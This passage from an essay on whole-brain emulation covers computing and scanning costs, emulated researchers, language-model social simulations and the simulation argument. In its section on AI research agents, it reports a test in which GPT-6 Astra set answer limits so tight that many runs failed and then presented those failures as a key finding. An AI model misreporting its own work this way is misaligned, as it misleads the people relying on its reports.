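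A more cautious calculation assumes that the average synapse receives four spikes a second, that sending spikes between chips triples the computation needed to handle them, and that rules for long-term learning double it again. The synapses then need about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the total rises to about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A reasonable range for this model is therefore 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that event-driven simulation, which updates a neuron whenever a spike arrives rather than at every time step, would help much. A neuron with 10,000 synapses receives about 10,000 spikes a second, so both methods take about the same amount of work. The 44-fold saving is consistent with this because it comes from updating synapses only when spikes arrive, while the neurons still advance step by step. Programmers can't expect another saving of that size from the neurons. Zanichelli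 and colleagues also warn that tracking so many events could reduce the saving when a large network is very active.

### Why memory becomes the limit

The computer has to store the state of every synapse, even idle ones that need no arithmetic. Three numbers and the address of the receiving neuron take about 16 bytes per synapse, or 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes) for 170 trillion synapses. The extra variables for long-term learning could double this, but storing some of the numbers less precisely would reduce the total, so a plausible range is 3 to 5 petabytes.

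The emulation's entire state has to be in the chips' own fast memory, because a spike could arrive at any synapse at any moment. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so holding the state takes between 37,500 and 62,500 chips. The arithmetic alone would require only about 5,000 to 15,000.

Schons gives a lower figure, 20,000 chips for a human-scale model, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. If these were H100s, they would hold 1.6 petabytes, or about nine bytes per synapse. An emulation that can learn needs 3 to 5 petabytes, so programmers would have to shrink its state by between half and two-thirds to fit. They might delete the weakest synapses, since a brain has many weak connections and fewer strong ones, but nobody has shown that a person's memories and habits would survive this. Using chips with more memory would be safer. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so between 10,400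 and 17,400 of them would hold the whole emulation, although each costs more than an H100.

How fast chips can read their memory also matters. If the program updated every synapse at every step, it would have to read 27 million terabytes a second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take about nine million chips. An event-driven program moves only about 11,000 terabytes a second at one spike per synapse. In principle, 20,000 chips could handle five times that, but they read scattered items much more slowly than long continuous blocks, so the margin may be small.

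This problem is likely to persist. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years the processing speed of leading hardware has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold.

### Chips, dollars and speed

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour. The table shows what this implies for models of differing detail.

| What is running | FLOP/s | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
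|---|---|---|---|
| Software that matches human abilities, at Carlsmith's estimate | 10¹⁵ | 15 | $30 |
| Event-driven emulation, compressed to 1.6 petabytes | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| The same emulation without the compression | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 37,500 to 62,500 | $75,000 to $125,000 |
| The same emulation with 100 compartments per neuron | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 90,000 | $180,000 |
| Small molecules in each compartment, at the 2008 estimate | 10²⁵ | 150 billion | $300 billion |

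Forecasts from 2025 put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together, these chips could run about 2,000 compressed emulations or between 640 and 1,070 uncompressed ones, but they would supply less than a thousandth of the computing power needed for one emulation at the level of small molecules. If research on emulated people received 1 per cent of the world's chips, it could run about 20 compressed emulations at a time.

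At $40,000 an hour, running one person continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. An hour of useful work could cost more than the figure in the table, because a faithful emulation would get tired. If it needed the same sleep and leisure as the original and worked eight hours in every 24, each working hour would cost $120,000. Pausing the emulation would save money but wouldn't let it rest.

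Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a complete body would take around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that. Together they would add well under 1 per cent to the computation needed to simulate the brain.

The operator also could not speed the person up very much. All the chips have to finish one 0.1-millisecond step before any can begin the next, so at real-time speed they have 100 microseconds for each step. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic for those takes about 22 microseconds. The emulation could therefore run at most four or five times as fast as a living brain, even if spikes passed between chips instantly. Using less precise arithmetic or spreading the neurons over more chips would raise this limit. But a message between machines takes at least a microsecond or so, which is as long as a whole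 step would last at a hundred times real-time speed.

### What computers have actually run

The largest simulations so far have run much more slowly than a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Fudan University's 86-billion-neuron model used 14,012 graphics chips and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, with the speed dropping when the neurons fired more often. According to Schons, the researchers simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would take about ten hours at the slowest speed.

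To keep the model manageable, the researchers reduced each neuron to a single point with about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The chips had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224 terabytes in total, which left fewer than five bytes for each of the model's 47.8 trillion synapses. The more detailed emulation would need 3 to 5 petabytes, 13 to 22 times as much. Schons attributes the slow speed mainly to communication, since the chips spent much of their time waiting for spikes from other chips.

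Researchers in Japan had earlier simulated a human-scale cerebellum, the part of the brain that contains most of its neurons, on 82,944 processors of the K supercomputer. The model had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, and ran 578 times slower than real time. In 2025 Japanese and American researchers used K's successor, Fugaku, to run a model of the whole mouse cortex. It had only about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but each neuron had several compartments, so it was closer in detail to the emulation in the estimates above. A human brain has about 6,500 times as many synapses as this model. Fugaku cost about $1 billion and can perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so by operation count alone it is already fast enough for the version of a human emulation that needs the least computation.

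A 2006 simulation suggests how misleading such counts can be. A team simulated 22 million six-compartment neurons with 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer capable of 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. It could have performed about six million operations per synapse in that time, whereas the step-by-step estimate above allows 80,000. Software has improved since then, but a human emulation that fell short of its theoretical speed by even a factor of ten would either run ten times slower or need many more chips.

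Programmers can also save memory by using more computing time. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, without enough memory to store the connections. His program generated them from a formula each time it needed them, and took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. This works for a made-up brain with random wiring but wouldn't work for an emulated person, because no formula can regenerate the connections formed over a particular person's life.

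### Scanning the brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's more cautious forecast implied that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by about 2023. This was accurate. By 2024 the American supercomputer El Capitan had passed 1.5 × 10¹⁸, and machines of its class typically cost about $600 million. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would also hold the emulation's state. But nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain, and doing so could cost far more than the computer.

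To map the wiring, technicians have to preserve a dead brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to show synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the imaging would take about 30,000 electron microscopes ten years. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, nearly a million times the memory needed to run the finished model. The best compression methods shrink such images by a factor of up to 128. Storing the compressed images at ordinary cloud prices of about $20 per terabyte a month would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year.

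Software then has to trace each neuron through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex already imaged, the corrections took experts more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. PATHFINDER, a newer program from Google, lets people check neurons about 84 times faster, at least in high-quality images of mouse brains. Even at that speed, the work would take nearly two million people a year.

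Schons expects software to take over almost all of this checking in the next few years. On that assumption, and at current equipment prices, he estimates that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each, because the microscopes could be reused. The cost per neuron has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would need to reduce it to about one cent.

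Researchers might map a brain with expansion microscopy, in which a gel swells the tissue to about 20 times its normal size. Ordinary light microscopes, which are much cheaper than electron microscopes, can then show the synapses. They can also show some of the proteins in each synapse, which electron microscopes mostly can't. Largely because of this technique and better tracing software, Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, had put the cost of checking the neurons alone at $7 billion to $21 billion. No one has tried expansion microscopy on anything close to a whole human brain.

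Schons estimates that the first complete human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and expects it by the late 2040s, although he says his date could be off by 20 to 50 years. This emulation would probably combine data from many brains rather than copy a particular person. Fitting a model to one person's brain would add a cost that Zanichelli and colleagues consider too uncertain to estimate.

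Each person needs to be scanned only once, but every running copy needs its own chips. At $40,000 an hour, one emulation could run for about 285 years before its running costs matched the $100 billion cost of the scan, so a project that ran only one copy would spend nearly all its money on the scan. With a thousand copies of the same person, running costs would exceed the cost of the scan in less than four months.

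Running costs are already low for small animals. Schons estimates that a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 20 chips, or $40 an hour at the same rate, and an ordinary gaming computer can run a model of a fly's brain.

### The price of a language model

In 2026, developers typically charge between $10 and $30 per million tokens of output from leading language models. A model that wrote 50 tokens a second would produce 180,000 in an hour, at a cost of $1.80 to $5.40. The cheapest emulation in the table costs roughly 7,000 to 22,000 times as much per hour. Developers also charge for the text a model reads, so a model that reads long documents can cost several times more, but this barely affects the comparison.

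The gap is even wider for a finished piece of work, because language models write quickly. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens and costs between 3 and 9 cents. If an emulated person took four hours to write it, the memo would cost $160,000. The original person might charge $200 an hour, or $800 for the memo.

Running an emulation makes financial sense only if the research depends on how the brain produces its behaviour, or on having a particular person. Someone who needed only the person's behaviour might get it more cheaply by training a smaller network to reproduce the emulation's responses. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, such a network might need about 15 chips instead of 20,000.

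The smaller network would be a learned imitation, although it would have much better training data than a diary or an interview could provide. The developer could ask the emulation about anything, including events the person had never mentioned, and could train the network on the activity of the emulated neurons. This training would probably work best for responses over a few seconds. To learn how the person changes over a year, the network would need examples of the emulation living through a year, and each example would cost about $350 million.

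## Having a simulated person do the research or make the judgement

In most of the uses described so far, researchers study the simulated person. Other proposals would have the simulated person do research or give advice. How faithful the model must be then depends on what its users want from it.

Suppose a foundation fights malaria with money from a founder who has died. It can take help from anyone or anything in developing a better vaccine, because a clinical trial will show whether the vaccine works. No trial can settle how to divide scarce doses fairly between infants and adults, so an adviser on that question has to care about roughly what people care about, even in situations that nobody has thought through. If the trustees want to know what the founder herself would have decided after a year of studying the question, the model has to start with her own values and then change its mind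 as she would have.

### Good research without a human model

AI systems already do a good deal of research without simulating any particular person. Developers first train language models to imitate human writing, then train them to get tasks right, which tends to make them less like people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, finish research work unaided. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research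 tasks* also gives success rates of 69 per cent for communication and 58 per cent for analysis.

OpenAI acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

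Researchers outside OpenAI have also found that newer models help more but still need supervision. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a training program with help from one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

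Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested AI models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65 per cent of the criteria for an employee's work. They did better on well-defined tasks than on those that called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees.

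An emulated scientist might have noticed that the limit was too low, but so might a living one, who costs far less. The foundation therefore has little reason to wait for an emulation to design its vaccine. The agents' success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months without any attempt to copy a human brain.

### The case for emulated researchers

Supporters of emulated researchers mostly want workers they can trust. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), the computer scientist David Dalrymple (known as davidad), Anders Sandberg (co-author of the 2008 roadmap) and Lisa Thiergart (of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) discuss a plan to create such researchers. Their concern is alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. If AI is advancing faster than alignment research, one response is to emulate alignment researchers and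 run the emulations faster. The emulations might also be safer than an AI system doing the same work, because they would begin with human values.

Davidad's plan starts from the fact that people can react in a fraction of a second. That is too fast for chemicals to spread far, so quick thinking must depend on electrical signals and on chemicals crossing the tiny gaps at synapses. A scan would therefore have to capture the shapes and connections of neurons and the proteins in their membranes that control these signals. Davidad thinks it about 70 per cent likely that identifying enough of these proteins will be a major obstacle.

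He would expand the brain tissue 11-fold in each direction, increasing its volume from 1,400 cubic centimetres to 1.9 cubic metres, and photograph it with light microscopes. Scanning it in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. He thought that with unlimited funding, the plan might produce human emulations before 2040.

Another argument in the dialogue is that people know roughly how human minds work and what it looks like when one goes wrong, so an emulated researcher who became paranoid or depressed would fail in a familiar way. Experimenters could also check whether the emulation's responses have the same causes as those in a biological brain, which would help them tell a human mind from something that only behaves like one.

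### Late, slow and possibly disturbed

The plan's first problem is timing. The human emulation that Schons expects by the late 2040s would probably be a composite of many brains, not a copy of one trusted researcher. Much more capable AI could speed up the work, but some steps are physical. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and engineers would want to test the whole process on a mouse before cutting up a human brain. Even with superhuman AI doing the planning and analysis, a year would be fast, so the emulated researchers would arrive after the AI systems they were supposed to make safe.

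Emulations would also be few and not very fast. One would cost roughly $40,000 an hour and occupy enough chips to run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model. At five times human speed, it would do five years of thinking in a year, which the foundation could also get by hiring five people for a year. The emulation could spend all five years on a single line of thought, which five people couldn't, but few projects would justify the extra cost.

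A more basic worry is that the copy might not be sane. Small changes in brain chemistry can alter a person considerably. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, some sedatives make it harder to form memories, and a one-amino-acid difference in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. Yet some patients can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue. This suggests that the brain's fast signals are fairly robust, while the slower processes that govern learning and mood are easier to upset. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might talk sensibly at first but gradually come to resemble someone who is drunk or mentally ill.

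Leaving out the slow processes would avoid some of these errors, but it would limit what the emulation could do. Davidad says that emulations made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn, like the patient H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories after brain surgery. In the comments on the dialogue, readers discuss a mathematics champion copied just before an exam. The copy might do well, since the champion had already learned the techniques over months of practice. But it couldn't master a new field, which alignment researchers would probably have to do. Davidad no longer pursues uploading, partly because he doesn't think it would solve the problem even with working plasticity.

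### Is a copied human easier to trust?

The argument for trusting an emulation is only as strong as the emulation is accurate. If engineers don't know how some part of the brain works, they may train a network to replace it, and it is easier to train a network to be useful than to make it work the way that part did. The resulting emulation could behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its artificial learning rules took over. Its designers would still be inclined to trust it as they would a human being.

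Even a perfect copy of a person would be in a situation no human has faced. It would know that others could pause, copy or alter it, and it might have great power. People who behave well in ordinary life don't always behave well with power. The scan would kill the volunteers, so they might be unusual people, although some commenters suggest that people with terminal illnesses would agree to it. Researchers also have much more experience testing and correcting language models than they would have with emulations.

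Supporters can reply that nobody fully understands language models either, and that people have been judging one another's characters for far longer than they have been testing AI. This reply is reasonable if the worry is lies or sudden breakdowns, but less convincing if it is a slow change in values, which even a person's friends can miss. One commenter on the dialogue doubts that good character would be enough, and guesses that ordinary human alignment researchers given a hundred years would settle on a plausible solution that turned out to be fatally wrong.

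A more modest proposal is to use an emulation as a reference for human values. AI developers could study how it weighs an infant's life against an adult's, or compare its decisions with those of their own systems. But people's values differ, so developers would need to scan and emulate many people to represent humanity. They can already interview living people, and language models have learned a great deal about people's values from human writing. Pew's results suggest that such models can still misjudge how common an opinion is, but developers can address that by asking more people. An emulation would be most useful for finding out what someone would think after years of reflection, but engineers would also find that the hardest part to get right.

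### Predicting what a person would conclude

Developers might be able to train a system to predict a person's considered judgement without scanning the person's brain. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) gave a precise version of this idea. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI system's goals by what people would want under better conditions for thinking, instead of writing them down directly.

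Researchers would record how a person responds to a large number of inputs and define a model of her as the simplest program that gives the same responses. The AI system's goal would be whatever this model would decide after thinking for an extremely long time with the help of a powerful computer. The system would estimate that decision and act on the estimate, without having to run all the thinking. In a later variant, the imagined people would review everything the system had done and give it a score between −1 and 1, and the system would choose actions that it expected to score well.

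Christiano thought the 2012 version was the first exactly specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. One difficulty is that the simplest program that matches a person's recorded responses may not think as that person does, and no record includes anyone who has thought about one question for a thousand years.

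Small errors can also add up. Suppose a model of the founder takes the same step in an argument as she would have 999 times out of 1,000. If e is the chance of a wrong step, its chance of staying on her path for n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model of a researcher has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each step right, its chance of matching her throughout is 37 per cent for 1,000 steps and 0.005 per cent for 10,000. If each mistake affected only one step, the model would get about one step wrong in the first 1,000. But if every step builds on the one before and the model never returns to her path after a mistake, an average of 368 of those steps will be ones she wouldn't have taken. Its accuracy may also fall once it leaves her path, because it will be working from thoughts unlike any in its training data.

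People notice some of their mistakes, and a model might too. If it has a chance r of returning to her path at each step, the share of steps it spends off the path settles at

e / (e + r)

With r at 10 per cent, this is about 1 per cent, however long the argument lasts. In vaccine research, failed experiments provide this kind of correction. In a question about values, there may be nothing outside the model to correct it, and a model whose values have shifted will judge its conclusions by its new values. Some divergence is harmless, since the founder might have reached a different conclusion if she had read the same books in another order, but a model that consistently leans one way is more worrying.

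Another way to limit the errors is to divide a hard question into many small ones, so that no simulated person has to think for long. The hypothesis that this works for most hard problems is called factored cognition. If it is true, even an emulation that can't form memories might be useful, but davidad is very unsure whether the hypothesis is true. The founder's change of mind over a year would be especially hard to divide up, because her thinking each month would depend on what she had come to believe earlier.

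Writing is also a poor record of how someone thinks. A letter in which the founder rejects a grant application contains her decision and perhaps two reasons, but it probably leaves out the options she dropped and the memory that made her uneasy about the applicant. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* argues that training a model on brain activity would be slightly better than training it on words, because brain activity gives more information about the processes that generate the words. But the model would still be extrapolating from examples and could go wrong in new situations. With an accurate emulation, researchers could work out what the brain would do by simulating the processes that cause its behavior.

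### Training a cheaper model on an emulation

If the foundation had an emulation of its founder, it could cut its costs by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation, a technique called distillation.

The network could learn much faster from the emulation's neural activity than from its words alone, so engineers could run the emulation for much less time. If each neuron fires once a second, the emulation produces more than two billion spikes for every bit of information in its speech. Many of those spikes would be redundant, but engineers could use the activity to train a separate network for each brain region, provided the brain divides neatly enough into regions.

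Short stretches of behaviour are easier to capture because there are more examples of them. An emulation that runs for a year provides about three million ten-second examples of how the founder responds, but only one example of how a year changes her. Engineers could restart it from the same saved state and run it through a different year, but each new example would take another year of computing at human speed, and some people would object morally to making a person live through it.

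The engineers could instead train the network on ten-second stretches and let it run for a year, hoping that it would also reproduce the gradual changes. It would have to predict three million stretches in a row, each starting where the last one ended. Even if it made a lasting mistake in only one stretch in a million, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of finishing the year without one. The network would also have to copy slow changes in the founder's synapses that barely affect what she does in any ten seconds, so a test on short conversations could miss the errors that matter most to the trustees.

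## Simulating whole societies and histories

In a simulated society, agents respond to each other's words, so one agent's error can spread to others. Social scientists still want such simulations because rumours, riots and fashions arise only when people react to one another. They have long used agent-based models, programs in which many simulated individuals follow hand-written rules while researchers observe the whole population. A language model can replace those rules and let the individuals talk to one another.

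### A town of 25 characters

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues built a small video-game-style town with 25 characters run by GPT-3.5. They wrote a paragraph about each character's job, family and friends, and the program stored its phrases as the character's first memories. The program then added a sentence to those memories for everything the character did, saw or heard.

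The list soon grew too long for a prompt, so the program chose memories by adding three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score fell by 0.5 per cent for every game hour since the program had last used it. The language model rated importance from 1, for events like brushing teeth, to 10, for events like a break-up. Relevance measured how close the memory's meaning was to the current situation. Two or three times a day, the program also had the model draw general conclusions from recent memories, such as that a student was dedicated to his research. It stored these conclusions too, along with the character's plans.

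At each step, the model wrote a sentence describing what a character was doing, and the game turned it into movement. Characters who met could talk, and both then stored the conversation.

The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, the intention of running for mayor. After two days of game time, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The number of pairs who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300. Isabella's invitation reached 12 characters, and five of them came to the party. Of the other seven, three said they had conflicting commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go.

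Park and colleagues confirmed from the stored conversations that the characters had received the news, but they didn't compare its spread with that in a real town. Instead, 100 people ranked the characters' interview answers by believability. The full system beat both versions with parts of the memory removed and paid workers who answered in character. Believability is a reasonable standard for a game, but a social scientist needs to know whether news in a real town would reach half the residents in two days.

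### From a town to a billion agents

The two-day simulation cost thousands of dollars. Even at $2,000, that is $40 per character per day, or $40 billion a day for a billion characters. Language models have become cheaper since then, and designers of larger societies also use them more sparingly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes several examples. Project Sid put up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took up jobs such as farming and mining and followed shared rules on taxation. AgentSociety has more than 10,000 agents who travel, work and shop in a simulated city. OASIS can run up to a million agents, partly because many are inactive at any moment and some actions don't require the language model. Its agents spread misinformation, split into opposing groups and went along with the majority.

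*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes Light Society, a much larger simulation. Its agents have profiles based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Language models run a small set of operations that update the agents and their surroundings, and an event queue determines which operation comes next. In one study, the agents played trust games, in which one player hands over money in the hope that the other will return some of it. As the population grew, differences between demographic groups became clearer and variation between individuals mattered less. In another study, opinions spread from influencers through a network of a billion agents.

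Simple averaging would produce much of the first pattern. If individual answers have a spread of 20 points, the average of 100 independent answers typically varies by 2 points and the average of a million by 0.02. A bigger simulation therefore gives a more precise estimate of what the language model does, which may not be what people do. If the model exaggerates differences between groups, as in Pew's simulated polls, a billion agents will reproduce the exaggeration.

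Real survey data can make a simulated population realistic at the start, but it doesn't show that the population will go on to behave realistically. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes methods for testing this as nascent. Some researchers have had agents repeat classic experiments, such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. These tests showed that agents can be unrealistically accurate. Another team compared a simulated social network with records from real social media, checking both what individuals did next and what happened overall. Checking both is a stronger test, because a model can get one right and the other wrong. According to *ABSClaw* (2026), developers usually build real data into a platform designed for one subject, which makes it hard to reuse elsewhere.

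### Why small errors grow

Errors that cancel out in a survey, where each simulated participant answers alone, can change the outcome completely when agents respond to one another.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that nearly identical crowds can behave very differently, using an example much like this one. A hundred people are standing in a square, and each will join a protest once enough others have. One person will start it alone, another will join after one person has, a third after two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up protesting. Now suppose a model mistakenly gives the person who needs one other protester a threshold of two, and the person who needs 99 a threshold of 98. The average threshold is still exactly right, but after the first person starts protesting, nobody follows.

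Interaction can also make agents too similar. Isabella rarely refused other characters' suggestions for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, even though these didn't suit her interests. Later she described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the language model's training as a helpful assistant made the characters too cooperative. If each conversation moved an agent's opinion 2 per cent of the way towards the model's usual view, a single survey question would hardly reveal the shift, but after 100 conversations only 13 per cent of the original difference would remain (0.98¹⁰⁰).

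*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) covers both kinds of failure and warns that they can produce artificial consensus or spurious polarisation. Adding agents doesn't solve the problem if they all run on the same model and share its biases. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) notes that agents tend to settle into an average persona, which removes the variety that drives many social outcomes. The protest, for example, depends on one unusual person who will start alone.

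A realistic pattern also doesn't reveal its cause. If agents on a simulated social network split into hostile camps, the cause might be how the network recommends posts, or the language model might have learned that people argue online. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect, then repeating the test with different models and wordings. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also argues that realism alone is not enough. If an effect disappears when researchers reword a prompt, it probably isn't a fact about society, and even if it persists, it is still only a hypothesis about people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* regards finding patterns and generating hypotheses as the main use of such simulations.

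### The computing cost of all human history

Historians have a further difficulty, because they can't repeat the events they study. With a good enough simulation, they could run Europe from 1900 a thousand times and count how often a world war began. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers the extreme case, a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor-simulation. He assumes that a computer would produce conscious experience if it reproduced a brain's processes in fine enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. His estimate of the cost is

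10¹¹ people × 50 years × 3 × 10⁷ seconds a year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second

Bostrom gives the result as roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but the factors multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷, which is 15 times as much. The error doesn't affect his argument, because he compares the total with a computer the mass of a large planet, which might perform 10⁴² operations a second. The simulation would use at most 15 millionths of that computer's power for one second, up from less than a millionth by his figures.

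The level of detail matters far more. The table extends the calculation to some of the other estimates for a single brain.

| Estimate for one brain | Operations per second | Total for 100 billion lives | Time on the planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's lowest | 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10³⁴ | 15 billionths of a second |
| Bostrom's highest | 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10³⁷ | 15 millionths of a second |
| Small molecules in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 25 minutes |
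| Positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 years |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 1.5 × 10⁶³ | Nearly 50 trillion years |

An ancestor-simulation would therefore be affordable for the owners of such a computer unless a faithful brain model has to include individual molecules.

The estimate leaves out the rest of the world, which Bostrom thinks would take little computing power by comparison. The simulator could omit the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars crudely and fill in microscopic details only when somebody looked. If someone noticed a mistake, the simulator could edit that person's brain or rewind a few seconds. The *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany a 2022 book by David Chalmers, point out that a simplified hurricane, for example, would leave subtly wrong traces that scientists could analyse later. Editing the scientists' brains would preserve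 the illusion but spoil the experiment for a historian who wanted to know what they would have done.

The calculation also does not cover where the simulated people would come from. There are no brain scans of medieval peasants, and the surviving records are far too sparse to reconstruct them. An ancestor-simulation would have to use invented people who might have lived, and its history would soon diverge from the real one. These differences might not matter to a historian studying how often a war breaks out, but they would matter to one studying what a particular king was thinking.

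### From cheap simulations to the simulation argument

Bostrom uses the low cost to argue that people like us may be simulated. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive long enough to have such computers, f_I the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then

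f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

Imagine that 10 per cent of civilisations survive long enough to be able to run ancestor-simulations, 1 per cent of those want to, and each of that 1 per cent runs a million. There would then be 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, and 99.9 per cent of people would be simulated. Because the number of simulations each willing civilisation runs could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations survive that long, almost none of those that do want to run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

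### Shadow-people

A simulation could also include only one person or a small group in full. The rest of humanity would be "shadow-people", Bostrom's term for people simulated just well enough that the fully simulated ones notice nothing suspicious. He doubts that this would help much, because it isn't clear how much less computation shadow-people would need, or whether anything could behave exactly like a human being without having experiences. Simulations of a single mind would also have to be about 100 billion times as common as simulations of all humanity for most simulated people to live in single-mind simulations.

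Whether they could be that common depends on whether shadow-people need lives of their own. Suppose each shadow needs a ten-thousandth of the computing power of a full person, which is roughly the present gap between a language model and the least demanding human emulation. With the computing power for one full history, a simulator could run about 10,000 histories that each contained one real person and 100 billion shadows. If the shadows ran only while the real person was dealing with them, each history would need little more computing power than one brain, and the simulator could run nearly 100 billion histories. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, mentions this possibility and suggests that simulators might also produce the shadows from stored statistical patterns that don't result in consciousness.

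Philosophers disagree about whether such shortcuts would work. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let’s Hope We’re Not Living in a Simulation*, imagines a simulation of one city, with fake news from outside and false memories for anyone who seems to have travelled. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that convincing fakes need something close to real people behind them. If he remembers a long video call from New York with Schwitzgebel in California, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation. A crude model of Schwitzgebel would be easy to detect. A good one would remember many other people, who would also turn up on calls, so the simulation of one city would soon have to include billions of people.

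Chalmers considers using language models as the stand-ins. Schwitzgebel has built one of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and some people couldn't tell its short answers from Dennett's own. But Chalmers regards such a model as a high-grade simulation itself, and thinks it far from clear that convincing human behaviour is possible without consciousness. Existing language models weaken part of his reply, since they can chat about San Francisco without simulating its streets. However, they learned to do so from the writing of people who had been there, and they tend to invent memories when someone questions them in detail.

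### Would researchers settle for imitations?

Today's social scientists simulate societies without, as far as anyone knows, creating conscious people. If future researchers could answer all their questions with better imitations, they would not need to emulate billions of brains for research, and very few simulated people would be conscious. This is a possible objection to the claim that we are probably simulated, but it depends on what researchers want to know, how many resources imitations require and which programs are conscious.

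Imitations would probably be good enough for many research questions. Schwitzgebel notes that present planet-scale simulations, such as climate models, treat people only as aggregates. Questions about how history might have gone differently are harder. A language model that plays the European governments of July 1914 may start a war because its training data includes the war they started. If the researcher changes the story so that the archduke survives, there is no record of what would have followed, and learned imitations are least reliable in unprecedented situations. A researcher who wanted to know why people acted as they did, or what it was like to be them, would have even more reason to prefer emulations.

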